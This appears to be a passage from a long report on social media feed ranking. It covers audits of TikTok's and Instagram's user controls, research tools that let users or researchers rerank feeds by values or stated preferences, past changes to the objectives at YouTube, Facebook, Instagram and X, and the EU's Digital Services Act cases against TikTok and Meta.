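Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults and adjusted the answers to match the age and sex of YouTube's adult US users. About 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed. Among those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it, so ignorance seems to be a bigger obstacle than reluctance. They rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for "Don't recommend channel", which only 35% knew about.

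### An audit of TikTok with cloned accounts

TikTok learns a lot from how long people watch, so its users send signals even when they press nothing. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, to separate the effect of the button from that of viewing. The new accounts started with equally personalised feeds, and the researchers then made them behave differently.

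The first experiment used copies of an account that had shown an interest in cooking. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not Interested". This last share was not significantly different from that of an account with no history of watching cooking videos. The copies that used the "Not Interested" button had watched each video before marking it, so the button outweighed the viewing time.

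The researchers then ran the experiment five times for each of three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. Pressing the button reduced videos on the topic more than skipping them did in ten of the fifteen runs, and the two worked about equally well in the other five. To find the button, users have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu.

In the last stage, some accounts stopped showing disinterest and began watching the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when such an account received significantly more of the topic than an account that kept rejecting it. Relapses occurred in eleven of the fifteen runs where accounts had skipped the topic, and in five of the fifteen where they had pressed the button. Only one of those five involved sports betting.

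A relapse isn't always a fault, because someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind, and a feed that ignored this would be irritating. But someone trying to stop betting may watch betting videos in a weak moment. The platform sees only that each person watched, so a system that treats viewing as renewed interest will sometimes recommend more of what a person had decided to avoid. A setting that lasted until the user removed it would prevent this, though it would occasionally be out of date.

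Results from automated accounts need some caution because real users also follow people, write comments and develop new interests while they reject old ones. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits after three years and found that the results had changed considerably, and that small differences in the simulated behaviour also affected them. Data obtained from TikTok suggested that its recommender may have ignored some accounts' explicit actions. An audit can therefore wrongly conclude that a button has no effect when the platform has ignored the account because it suspects a bot.

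No independent audit of Your Algorithm seems to exist yet. In a brief test for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" as a topic and soon saw a clip that had that label but showed skiing.

### Serving requests or collecting better data

Tuning controls can be read as giving people what they ask for within a ranked feed or, more sceptically, as supplying better data about preferences to a system that still pursues engagement. Both readings can be true. If someone asks for more football and then watches more of it, the user and the company both gain, and nobody can tell from the outcome which aim the control serves. Mosseri described giving users this power as "in our best interest as a business".

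The two readings predict different things only when people ask for something that reduces their engagement. *CLEAR* (2026), a paper on recommending videos through interests users state in ordinary language, suggests that this happens. Instagram Reels viewers who had declared at least one interest liked 11.55% of the videos matched to a declared interest, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. The ratio of positive to negative taps on the feedback controls was more than twice as high for matched videos. But people skipped the matched videos more often and spent less time on them.

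This comparison was not randomised, and the matching was imperfect. In a separate evaluation, judges accepted about 77% of the links the system made between a person's past activity and a stated interest, so some of the skipped videos may not have fit the request. The pattern still resembles the difference Milli and colleagues found on Twitter between the political posts that held people's attention and those they said they wanted.

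Where such videos would rank depends on the ranking's weights. Suppose the chance of a long view is 0.36 for a matched video and 0.40 for another. If a like and a long view both have a weight of 1, the matched video scores about 0.476 and the other 0.499, so the video that the user did not ask for ranks higher. The matched video comes first only if the weight of a like is more than about 2.4 times that of a long view.

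Meta's descriptions of Instagram's ranking include signals of both stated interest and engagement. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, the models predict how likely someone is to tap "Interested" if asked, and how long they will watch Reels after opening one from the feed. A language model also judges how informative a post is. A companion page, *Instagram Feed AI system*, lists a prediction of how likely the first post is to keep someone in the feed for the rest of the visit. Neither page gives weights, so readers cannot tell how much a stated interest counts relative to another ten minutes of viewing.

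Researchers outside Instagram could help to settle the question with cloned accounts like those of Kaplan and colleagues. They could use Your Algorithm to request less of a topic once, then have the accounts watch every video on that topic to the end. If the topic stayed rare for months, Instagram would be honouring the request despite losing some engagement. If it returned within days, the request would be one more input that later behaviour can outweigh. A parallel test, in which accounts requested more of a topic and then skipped its videos, would show whether Instagram treats requests that would increase viewing the same way as requests that would reduce it.

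The company could run a more direct test by honouring requests strictly for one random group and treating them as an ordinary input for another. It could then compare how much time each group spent in the app and whether people said, some weeks later, that they were getting what they had asked for. The most revealing evidence would be which version the company then chose to keep. If Instagram kept the strict version even though people spent 5% less time in the app, that would show that its launch metrics included something besides engagement.

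The choice of measure matters because more use of a control does not mean that it works. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a months-long live test of a system that lets adults in the United States and Canada steer a feed by conversation. The full system made the feed more relevant. When the researchers added only the new feedback buttons, clicks rose by 3.3% but the feed's quality did not improve significantly. A company that reported only the clicks could present this as a gain in user control.

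Present evidence favours the sceptical reading of the ranking objective, since no major platform's topic control is known to let users change what the score rewards. The favourable reading also has some support. On TikTok, a tap on "Not Interested" counted for more than a complete viewing, which would be surprising if the system optimised only for watch time.

Tuning controls may also weaken the pressure that opt-outs create. A person who would have left the ranked feed because of one tiresome topic can now remove the topic and stay. That person is probably better off, and the company keeps the revenue. But if people blame the topics they see rather than the way the system chooses among them, fewer will leave when the ranking gives more weight to engagement.

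## Experiments in which users or outsiders set the ranking

Researchers have found ways to change how feeds rank content without the platform's help. Some of their tools let people set the ranking weights for their own feed. In other experiments, the researchers chose a new objective and tested it on volunteers.

### Reordering a feed from outside

A browser extension is a small program that can alter a web page before the user sees it. When someone opens X's "For You" feed, the extension intercepts the posts that X has sent and passes them to an outside server. The server rates each post, usually with a language model, and the extension shows the posts in the new order. The extension can rearrange only the posts that X's own ranking has selected, and it doesn't work in X's phone app.

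Even so, the order of posts affects which ones people choose. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed and asked which posts they would like to read further. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%, although participants rarely said position had influenced them. They did not rate the lower posts as any less relevant, trustworthy or well made.

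The social network Bluesky gives outsiders more freedom because its published technical rules, the AT Protocol, allow anyone to fetch posts and offer a feed. Once a user adds the feed to the Bluesky app, the app requests it from the developer's server, which selects the posts. The developer can draw on posts from across the network without starting from the platform's shortlist.

Either method can replace the platform's objective or mix it with another. A simple mixture is

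score = (1 − m) × engagement + m × value

Here value is a rating of some quality the user wants, such as calm or usefulness, and m is its weight, from 0 to 1. Suppose the invented posts A and B keep their first engagement scores, 0.60 and 1.00, and have value scores of 0.9 and 0.2. A then scores 0.60 + 0.30m and B scores 1.00 − 0.80m, so B ranks above A until m reaches about 0.36, and A ranks above B after that.

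Whoever sets m therefore has more power than whoever sets the value scores. If value scores run from 0 to 1, a platform could give users a slider for every quality they care about, keep m at 0.1, and B would stay ahead of A wherever users put the sliders. The m at which the two posts change places also depends on the rating scale. With value ratings from 0 to 6, it would be about 0.09, so a company that announced a "30% weight on well-being" would have told the public very little.

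### Sliders for human values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a tool that in effect sets m to 1, though only within the posts X supplies. The tool uses 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. The theory places them in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides.

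GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, gives each post a score from 0 to 6 for each value, where 0 means the post either contradicts the value or does not express it. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The tool multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. If someone sets caring to 1 and power to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for power gets (4 × 1) + (2 × −0.5) = 3. Tied posts stay in X's order.

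The researchers checked the model against 4,562 posts that people had labelled. On a scale of 0 to 6, its scores differed from the consensus by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 for an individual human's. The model was therefore about as reliable as one person, but an error of nearly a point is large on that scale.

In a first experiment, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. The tool then ranked posts from each participant's own feed by one value they held strongly. Participants compared this feed with X's, both unlabelled, and chose the one they thought contained more of that value. They were right 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Among values that more than a few participants tested, accuracy ranged from 47% for avoiding upsetting other people to 90% for caring.

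A second experiment let 250 people set the weights themselves. Everyone saw all 19 sliders, but participants were split into six groups that could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19 of them. Participants watched their feed change as they adjusted it. They then saw four new pairs of feeds, each with 20 posts drawn from about 210, and tried to pick the feed in each pair that used their settings.

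People who had moved one slider chose correctly 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. If participants guessed whenever they did not recognise their feed, they recognised it in about 45% of trials with one slider and 23% with more. Accuracy did not clearly fall further as people moved additional sliders. The difference between one slider and several comes from an exploratory analysis, and the planned test for a steady decline was not significant. A smaller check replaced X's feed with a random shuffle and gave similar results, so participants were not merely spotting X's familiar order.

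The six groups did not differ significantly in how much effort they felt the task took, though the average was lowest in the one-slider group, at 1.42 on a seven-point scale. In their comments, people with few sliders complained about having to choose among values that all mattered to them, and some of those with 19 sliders said there were too many.

The new feeds ranked posts in an order almost unrelated to X's. Among the 47 people who could use every slider, the average rank correlation between the two orders was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. X's feeds had expressed pleasure and novelty most strongly. The users' settings raised content about the welfare of others far more than content about status or success. However, every value rose somewhat, partly because the method adds scores together and so favours posts that express many values.

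Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, gave users many more values to choose from. They collected 145 values from six earlier lists, then reduced them to 78 by dropping those that a single post cannot express and merging those that usually occurred together. Their extension gathers about 70 posts from X, rates each from 0 to 2 on the values the user has chosen, and reorders the feed in five to ten seconds.

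In interviews, 10 of 12 users preferred the full library to a shorter list. The researchers then gave 257 people ten minutes with the tool, 44 of them with all 78 values. Those 44 used about 38 values each on average. Favourites included cheerfulness and quality of content, and spam was the least wanted. People with a short list gave equality an average weight of 0.50, while people with the full library gave it 0.07. The second group seem to have spread their preferences over more specific values, such as tolerance and compassion.

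Setting more values may let people describe their wishes more precisely, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that people struggle to recognise the result of even a few. Someone who sets 38 weights might not notice if the system ignored half of them. That would be a much bigger problem if the sliders were run by a platform whose interests differed from its users' than in a research tool.

### Feeds built from written requests

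Sliders let users adjust only what the designer thought to include. *Bonsai* describes a system in which Bluesky users write what they want in ordinary language. A language model suggests sources and turns the request into rules, such as "include posts about quantum computing" or "limit posts about politics", which the user can edit. It then scores every candidate post from 0 to 10 against those rules and removes those that score 0.

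The system ranks the remaining posts in three lists, by relevance, recency and popularity. Popularity is the number of likes, plus three times the number of reposts and twice the number of replies. A post earns points for its place in each list, and the user decides how much each list counts. Engagement is still part of the formula, but users can set its weight, which they cannot do with the platforms' own topic controls.

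Fifteen people used the system for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Reviewers judged that 70% of a sample of posts were relevant to the request and that 7% should have been excluded. Some participants felt freer because their likes and replies no longer trained an algorithm. If many people felt the same, such feeds would remove much of the reason for the strategic behaviour in the earlier music-player experiment.

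Four of the fifteen participants put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made small changes and were content. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. One participant wanted more control but also wanted "to continue to be lazy". All but one of the participants were academics, who probably find it easier than most people to write instructions for a language model.

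Part of the difficulty is that people do not know in advance what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the "articulation gap". Someone may ask for funny posts without considering how much sarcasm they can stand. In their experiment, 400 people first described a feed in writing. A language model then interviewed some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post that would help or annoy them. The rest received similar guidance in writing and revised their descriptions alone.

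Among those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their original description, and 23% had no preference. With written guidance alone, preferences were almost evenly split. Interviews could therefore make written requests more useful. Participants reported no significant extra strain from the interview, but they had set aside time for the study.

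### A new objective for people who did not choose it

Other researchers have chosen the new objective themselves to learn how it would affect ordinary users. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied hostility between American parties in the summer before the 2024 election. Their browser extension used a language model to check each political post on X for eight features, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

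The study lasted ten days, with the feed unchanged for the first three. One experiment then moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of its 727 participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. Another added extra hostile posts for half of its 529 participants. Every group had the same three-second delay when the feed loaded, so the delay could not explain any difference between groups.

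Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility ended 2.1 points warmer than their control group, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 4.1. Those who saw more ended 2.5 points colder than theirs. Anger and sadness moved in the expected directions while people were using X, but emotions did not differ significantly after the study. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

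The effect on engagement is less certain. The 2024 version of the paper reported no measurable change in time on X, likes or reshares. According to ScienceBlog, people who saw less hostile content spent somewhat less time on the platform and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged with the posts they saw at slightly higher rates. The University of Washington's *study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) reports that the team has released its code for others to build on.

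In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested several objectives at once in a much larger experiment. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, chose three entries and added two of their own. They ran all five through an extension on Facebook, Reddit and X. The study ran for six months around the 2024 election, and each of its 9,386 participants got either one of the five algorithms or the platform's default ranking.

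| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Fall, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Fall, not significant |
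| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Fall, not significant |
| Add News | Inserted posts on matching topics from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

Averaged over all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, because they felt both warmer towards opponents and cooler towards their own side. Whether feeling cooler towards one's own side is an improvement is a matter of opinion. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

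Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance, and only three changed: polarisation, time on the platforms and users' reported experiences. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. The extension didn't change feeds on people's phones, so participants probably saw many posts in the platforms' usual order. A platform that adopted one of these rankings everywhere might produce larger effects, since friends and creators would respond too. Creators might also learn to write posts that the classifier rates as compassionate even though they aren't.

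The effects on time spent were small and differed by platform. People with the new rankings spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Diverse Approval was the only new ranking that reduced time on X. These figures cover only desktop use, so they would not include time that people shifted to their phones.

The small losses fit the earlier model of platform profits, because a revenue curve is almost flat near its peak. In the model's example, reducing the push for engagement from 1 to 0.9 would cost the company 0.1% of the revenue from each user in the ranked feed, while reducing it to 0.5 would cost 2.3%. A small loss from the first reduction therefore does not mean that further reductions would cost as little. The gain on X suggests that its ranking was not at the peak to begin with, at least for time spent on desktop computers.

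Users' experiences got slightly worse, by an average of 0.038 standard deviations across rankers on a four-question index covering the previous two weeks. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the fall, with drops of 0.068 and 0.064. Add News reduced polarisation the most, but also did the most reported harm to users' experience. Perhaps news is unpleasant to read, or the inserted posts displaced ones people cared about. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker reduced polarisation almost as much with no significant harm to experience, so it is more promising than Add News for a feed that people are free to leave.

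### Ranking by what people say they want

A ranking could use each person's stated preferences instead of the researchers' values. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly 20 posts that each Twitter user in their study had rated. They scored a post 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if they did not and 0 if they were indifferent, then kept each user's ten highest-scoring posts.

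The simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and hostile, mainly because it left out posts from the other side and posts attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People who choose their own feed may therefore enjoy it more and hear less from people they disagree with.

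A small change to the formula avoided much of this. When posts had equal preference scores, Milli and colleagues put the less hostile ones first instead of choosing at random. This made the feed far less hostile without adding more posts from the reader's own side, and users' preferences still decided most of the order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which a platform limits how far each user can raise or lower the presence of a value in their feed relative to the population norm.

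The simulation is a weak test of a real feed. Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of the 20 posts. A platform could choose from thousands, including civil posts from political opponents, which were rare in this sample. It would also have to predict users' preferences, because nobody rates every post they see.

### Would people choose a different ranking?

Piccardi's and Stray's experiments show that outsiders can rank live feeds by a different objective, in Stray's case for months, without a collapse in use. They do not show that people would choose that objective, because the researchers assigned the rankings. A reader who does not notice that hostile posts are gone is also unlikely to look for a setting that removes them.

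The studies of user control come closer to measuring demand, but they don't make the comparison needed to measure it. Kolluri and colleagues compared a long menu with a short one, and Popowski and colleagues compared two feeds that users had described themselves. Participants in the slider experiment had to identify their feed, not say whether they liked it, and they used the tool for a single session. Milli and colleagues did ask about preferences. Users rated posts from Twitter's engagement ranking slightly higher overall than chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political posts lower.

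The Bonsai trial gives the best indication of what users would freely choose, since participants could return to their old feeds at any time. One participant wanted to make a Bonsai feed about college sport the default. Another went back to the feed of followed accounts after finding that the posts they engaged with most came from people they already followed. The trial had fifteen volunteers, so neither case is strong evidence about the public.

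A stronger test would be a paid trial like the one with Bing, but for a value-based feed on X. A comparison group would use an extension that kept X's order but added the same delay, so that researchers could separate the effect of the new order from that of the delay. If a third of people kept the new feed after the payments stopped, as happened with Bing, that would show demand that the present settings do not meet.

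### Third-party rankers

In 2020, a Stanford University group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed that large platforms let outside companies filter and rank content for users, a service it called middleware. Users would keep their accounts and contacts but choose which company ranked their feed. Kolluri and colleagues propose a smaller version, a "marketplace of values" in which communities publish definitions of what they want to see and anyone can subscribe to them.

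Bluesky already works somewhat like this. Developers have built tools such as Skyfeed and Graze that let people assemble a feed from rules about topics, keywords and authors. Popowski and colleagues report that there are tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. The technology therefore works at a modest scale, but these figures don't measure what share of Bluesky's users spend much time in such feeds. Someone who adds a feed of bird photographs may still read the news in another feed.

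Cost is one objection to going further. *Bonsai* used a large language model to plan each feed and judge every post, and reports that this would be too expensive and too slow for a big platform. The cost depends largely on whether one rating of a post can serve many users. Suppose a service has 10,000 users with 200 candidate posts each per day, and the average post is a candidate for 50 of them. Scoring each post against every user's own written request would take two million ratings a day, while scoring each post once on fixed values, as the sliders do, would take 40,000. Fixed values are far cheaper to run but less able to capture what an individual wants.

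An outside ranker also has to see the feed. The extension from *Alexandria* sends each post to the researchers' server, where a commercial language model rates it. On X, that could include posts that people agreed to share only with approved followers. A user's list of wanted and unwanted values can also reveal political or religious views, and written requests can be more intimate. One *Bonsai* participant wanted to see less of a political conflict because it was affecting their mental health. Bluesky avoids part of this privacy problem because its posts are public, but users still reveal to the ranker what they want to read.

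Access is a harder problem outside open networks. An extension depends on the platform's web page, so a redesign can break it, and it gets only the few dozen posts the platform sends at a time. A person who asks for more posts about local history will get none if X's ranking did not select any. Bluesky lets a ranker search more widely, but outside developers cannot put their controls inside its app. Bonsai's users therefore had to open a separate site to change their feed, and several wanted to make corrections while reading it. A law could require large platforms to give outside rankers access to candidate posts, though lawmakers would have to settle the privacy question first.

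Even with access, few people may switch to a third-party ranker. Switching takes more effort than an ordinary opt-out, because users have to find a ranker, trust it and often explain what they want. The Bonsai paper warns of "user agency theatre", in which a company uses controls that hardly anyone touches to justify keeping its profitable ranking. Ready-made feeds from familiar organisations, such as a newspaper or a sports club, would take much less effort than writing instructions.

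Third-party rankers would also need revenue. A ranker that charged a subscription would have a reason to keep its users satisfied, but most people are used to getting feeds free. If it sold advertising instead, it would earn more when users scrolled for longer, so it could end up choosing similar weights to the platform it replaced.

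## What has led platforms to change their ranking objectives

Platforms have changed what they optimise several times, and a good deal is publicly known about why they made some of these changes. If opt-outs influence ranking objectives, they should sometimes appear among the reasons, but no public account of a major change seems to mention them. Companies have acted because people used the product less, because surveys contradicted their metrics or because a rival was growing. At X, the owner's wishes also mattered. European regulators have recently begun to challenge ranking objectives directly.

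### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time and surveys

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click. This rewarded misleading titles, because a click counted even if the viewer left after ten seconds. In 2012 the company began to favour videos that kept people watching. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, wrote in a 2021 blog post that views immediately fell by 20%.

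YouTube changed its launch metric as well as its ranking. In John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018), Goodrow recalls sending YouTube's leaders an email in 2011 with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". The company then set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Managers who still judged tests by views would probably have rejected a version that reduced views by a fifth.

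People can also spend a long time watching videos they later consider a waste of time. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. According to Goodrow's post, the company counts time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

With invented numbers, each of the three objectives puts a different video first.

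| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Share of that time rated highly | Expected minutes | Expected valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 12% | 1 | 50% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Long argument | 5% | 6 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Repair guide | 4% | 5 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 |

YouTube added measures of satisfaction to its ranking system while keeping older ones such as clicks and viewing time. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), a paper by Google researchers, describes a YouTube system that predicted all of these, using likes and ratings to measure satisfaction. Engineers set the weight of each prediction by hand, and the paper does not give the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much a good rating counted compared with another ten minutes of viewing.

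Goodrow presents these changes as the company's own judgement about what viewers value. Outside pressure had more effect on how YouTube treated particular kinds of video. After advertisers found their ads beside extremist videos in 2017, YouTube tightened its rules on which videos could earn ad revenue. In 2019, after years of criticism in the press, it began to recommend fewer conspiracy videos. Neither measure changed the general objective.

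A company can also discover that it was measuring its metric over too short a period. According to Goodrow, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos in 2015. A one-week test might have shown a decline.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", known inside the company as MSI. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Later that month the company reported that changes it had already made, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users.

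Zuckerberg publicly justified the change by citing research suggesting that contact with friends was better for people than passive viewing. Facebook also had a commercial reason, according to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021. People had been commenting and posting less during 2017, and staff feared that they might eventually stop using Facebook.

The change affected both the launch metric and the weights. According to the Journal, the new system gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. Suppose post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a significant comment, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment. A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.35. B ranks higher whenever a significant comment is worth more than about 19 likes, so a weight of 30 favours posts that start discussions, including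 angry ones. The documents show that Facebook's researchers warned of this, and that political parties in Europe told the company they had shifted towards more negative posts.

Facebook later changed some weights, but its reluctance to reduce meaningful social interactions (MSI), the metric that had justified the 2018 change, limited how far it corrected that change. In 2020 staff proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to spread through long chains of resharing. In a note on Zuckerberg's response, quoted by the Journal, an employee wrote that the company "wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook removed the boost for political and health posts but not for all content.

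The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had cut the weight of an angry emoji in its ranking from five likes to four in 2018, then to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September. Company researchers had found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation or abuse. After the last cut, people saw less of both, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

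In another attempt, Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to rank the bad ones lower. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that this reduced objectionable content but also made people open Facebook less often, so the company approved a weaker version. According to an internal summary, the results were good except that the change "led to a decrease in sessions".

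Facebook had research in the first case and surveys in the second, and both pointed towards a better feed. The cases differed in how the change affected use. In the second, a fall in sessions worked against the proposed change, although an opt-out is supposed to restrain a platform through much the same measure. Facebook responds to lost use by keeping whichever ranking loses less of it, which may not be the ranking users would endorse.

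### Instagram's retreat in July 2022

In July 2022 Instagram ended a test of full-screen photos and videos and temporarily cut the number of recommended posts in its feed. The celebrities Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian had just shared a post asking the company to "Make Instagram Instagram again". Adam Mosseri explained the decision in an interview for Platformer's *Instagram walks back its changes*.

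Mosseri separated several complaints that critics had combined. Some people disliked the full-screen design, others the growth of video, and others did not want posts from accounts they didn't follow. Creators were also unhappy about how few people saw their work.

| Complaint | What Mosseri said about the evidence | What Instagram did |
|---|---|---|
| Full-screen design | People were frustrated and usage was weak | Ended the test |
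| Too many recommendations | Too few of the recommended posts were good enough | Cut them for a time |
| Too much video | People were sharing video more and interacting with it more | Continued to support it |

People complained about all three, so complaints alone did not decide the outcome. Instagram abandoned the design when its own data supported the criticism, and kept promoting video when the data did not. Casey Newton, who interviewed Mosseri for Platformer, compared this to Facebook's early decision to keep its News Feed, which people criticised but spent more time on. Mosseri agreed there were parallels, particularly for video.

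The weak usage figures came from the design test, which covered a small percentage of users. They did not measure how many people left the ranked feed, although Instagram had brought back a chronological option four months earlier. Mosseri gave no usage figures for recommendations, only a judgement about quality.

Instagram kept its objective. Mosseri said recommendations would grow again once the company had improved them. That same week, Zuckerberg had said that recommendations made up about 15% of what people saw on Facebook, and more on Instagram. He said the share would reach around 30% by the end of 2023. In April 2024 he told investors that it had reached about 30% on Facebook and more than half on Instagram.

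Meta still faced pressure to compete with TikTok after the protest. It had just reported its first fall in quarterly revenue, while the time people spent watching Reels had grown by 30% in a quarter. In 2025, the judge in the US Federal Trade Commission's monopoly case against Meta found that Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time viewing posts from friends.

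### X since 2023

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. In October 2023 he said that its algorithm "tries to optimize time spent on X", to explain why posts with links to other sites did badly. In January 2025 he said the goal was "unregretted user-seconds". He promised to promote more informative and entertaining posts, saying that negative ones increased the total time people spent on X but not the time they were glad to have spent.

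The second goal sounds like YouTube's valued watch time, but X has not published a way to measure regret. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the company changed its launch metric or only how it describes that metric.

Relative to a like, a reply counted for much less in X's August 2026 code than in its 2023 code. The code does not include the reasons for the change. In July 2026, when X boosted posts between people who follow each other, its head of product cited unpleasant reply sections, which suggests that complaints or the staff's own experience played a part.

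At least one change served Twitter's owner, Elon Musk. In February 2023 the reporters Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that engineers had boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. Musk had been angry that President Biden's post about the Super Bowl drew more views than his own. No launch metric would have justified this change, so it is an exception to the pattern at Facebook and YouTube, where changes had to pass tests.

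X is also where an effect of opt-outs should be easiest to find. Its chronological feed is one tap away from the ranked one, and 24% of the people in the 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues were already using it. Yet nothing in Musk's statements or X's published code suggests that the number of people using the chronological feed influenced the ranking weights.

### The European cases against TikTok and Meta

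The European Commission has begun to challenge ranking objectives under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require very large platforms to assess the harm their systems could do and take effective measures against it.

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system" as the problems. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt the recommender. It thought the existing time-management tools were too easy to dismiss. It also objected that TikTok's risk assessment had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night.

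TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) lists personalised recommendation algorithms among the features at issue, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission found Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health. Stanciuc's *EU* (2026) puts the possible fine at up to $12 billion.

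On 6 November, the Commission issued further findings against TikTok that dealt more directly with the ranking objective. It argued that the "For You" feed can lead people into "rabbit holes", in which watching a few videos about sadness or body image brings a long series of similar ones. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials believed this was the first enforcement action anywhere to directly challenge a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

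Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained TikTok's internal documents and data. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because the case concerned repetition, not content removal. They did not need the exact algorithm. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so independent researchers cannot yet check the results.

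The Commission also found TikTok's own remedies ineffective. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. This is consistent with the cloned-account audit by Kaplan and colleagues, in which the button worked well at first but the topic sometimes returned when accounts began watching videos about it again.

*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that regulators want TikTok to change how it ranks videos, by giving more weight to people's explicit preferences and no longer relying on viewing time. They also want user controls to be more accessible. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it already gave users "direct and intuitive control". Regulators made the findings even though European users have been able to turn off personalisation on TikTok since 2023.

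### What a change to the weights would leave alone

If TikTok removed viewing time from its score and ranked by likes, follows and "not interested" taps, it would still have to choose weights for these signals. A company that judged its tests by viewing time would choose weights that raised viewing by 1% over weights that reduced it by 4%. It would then have selected the score for its effect on viewing time, even though the score no longer included it. To prevent this, the Commission would need to examine how TikTok decides which version to release, as well as the formula in use.

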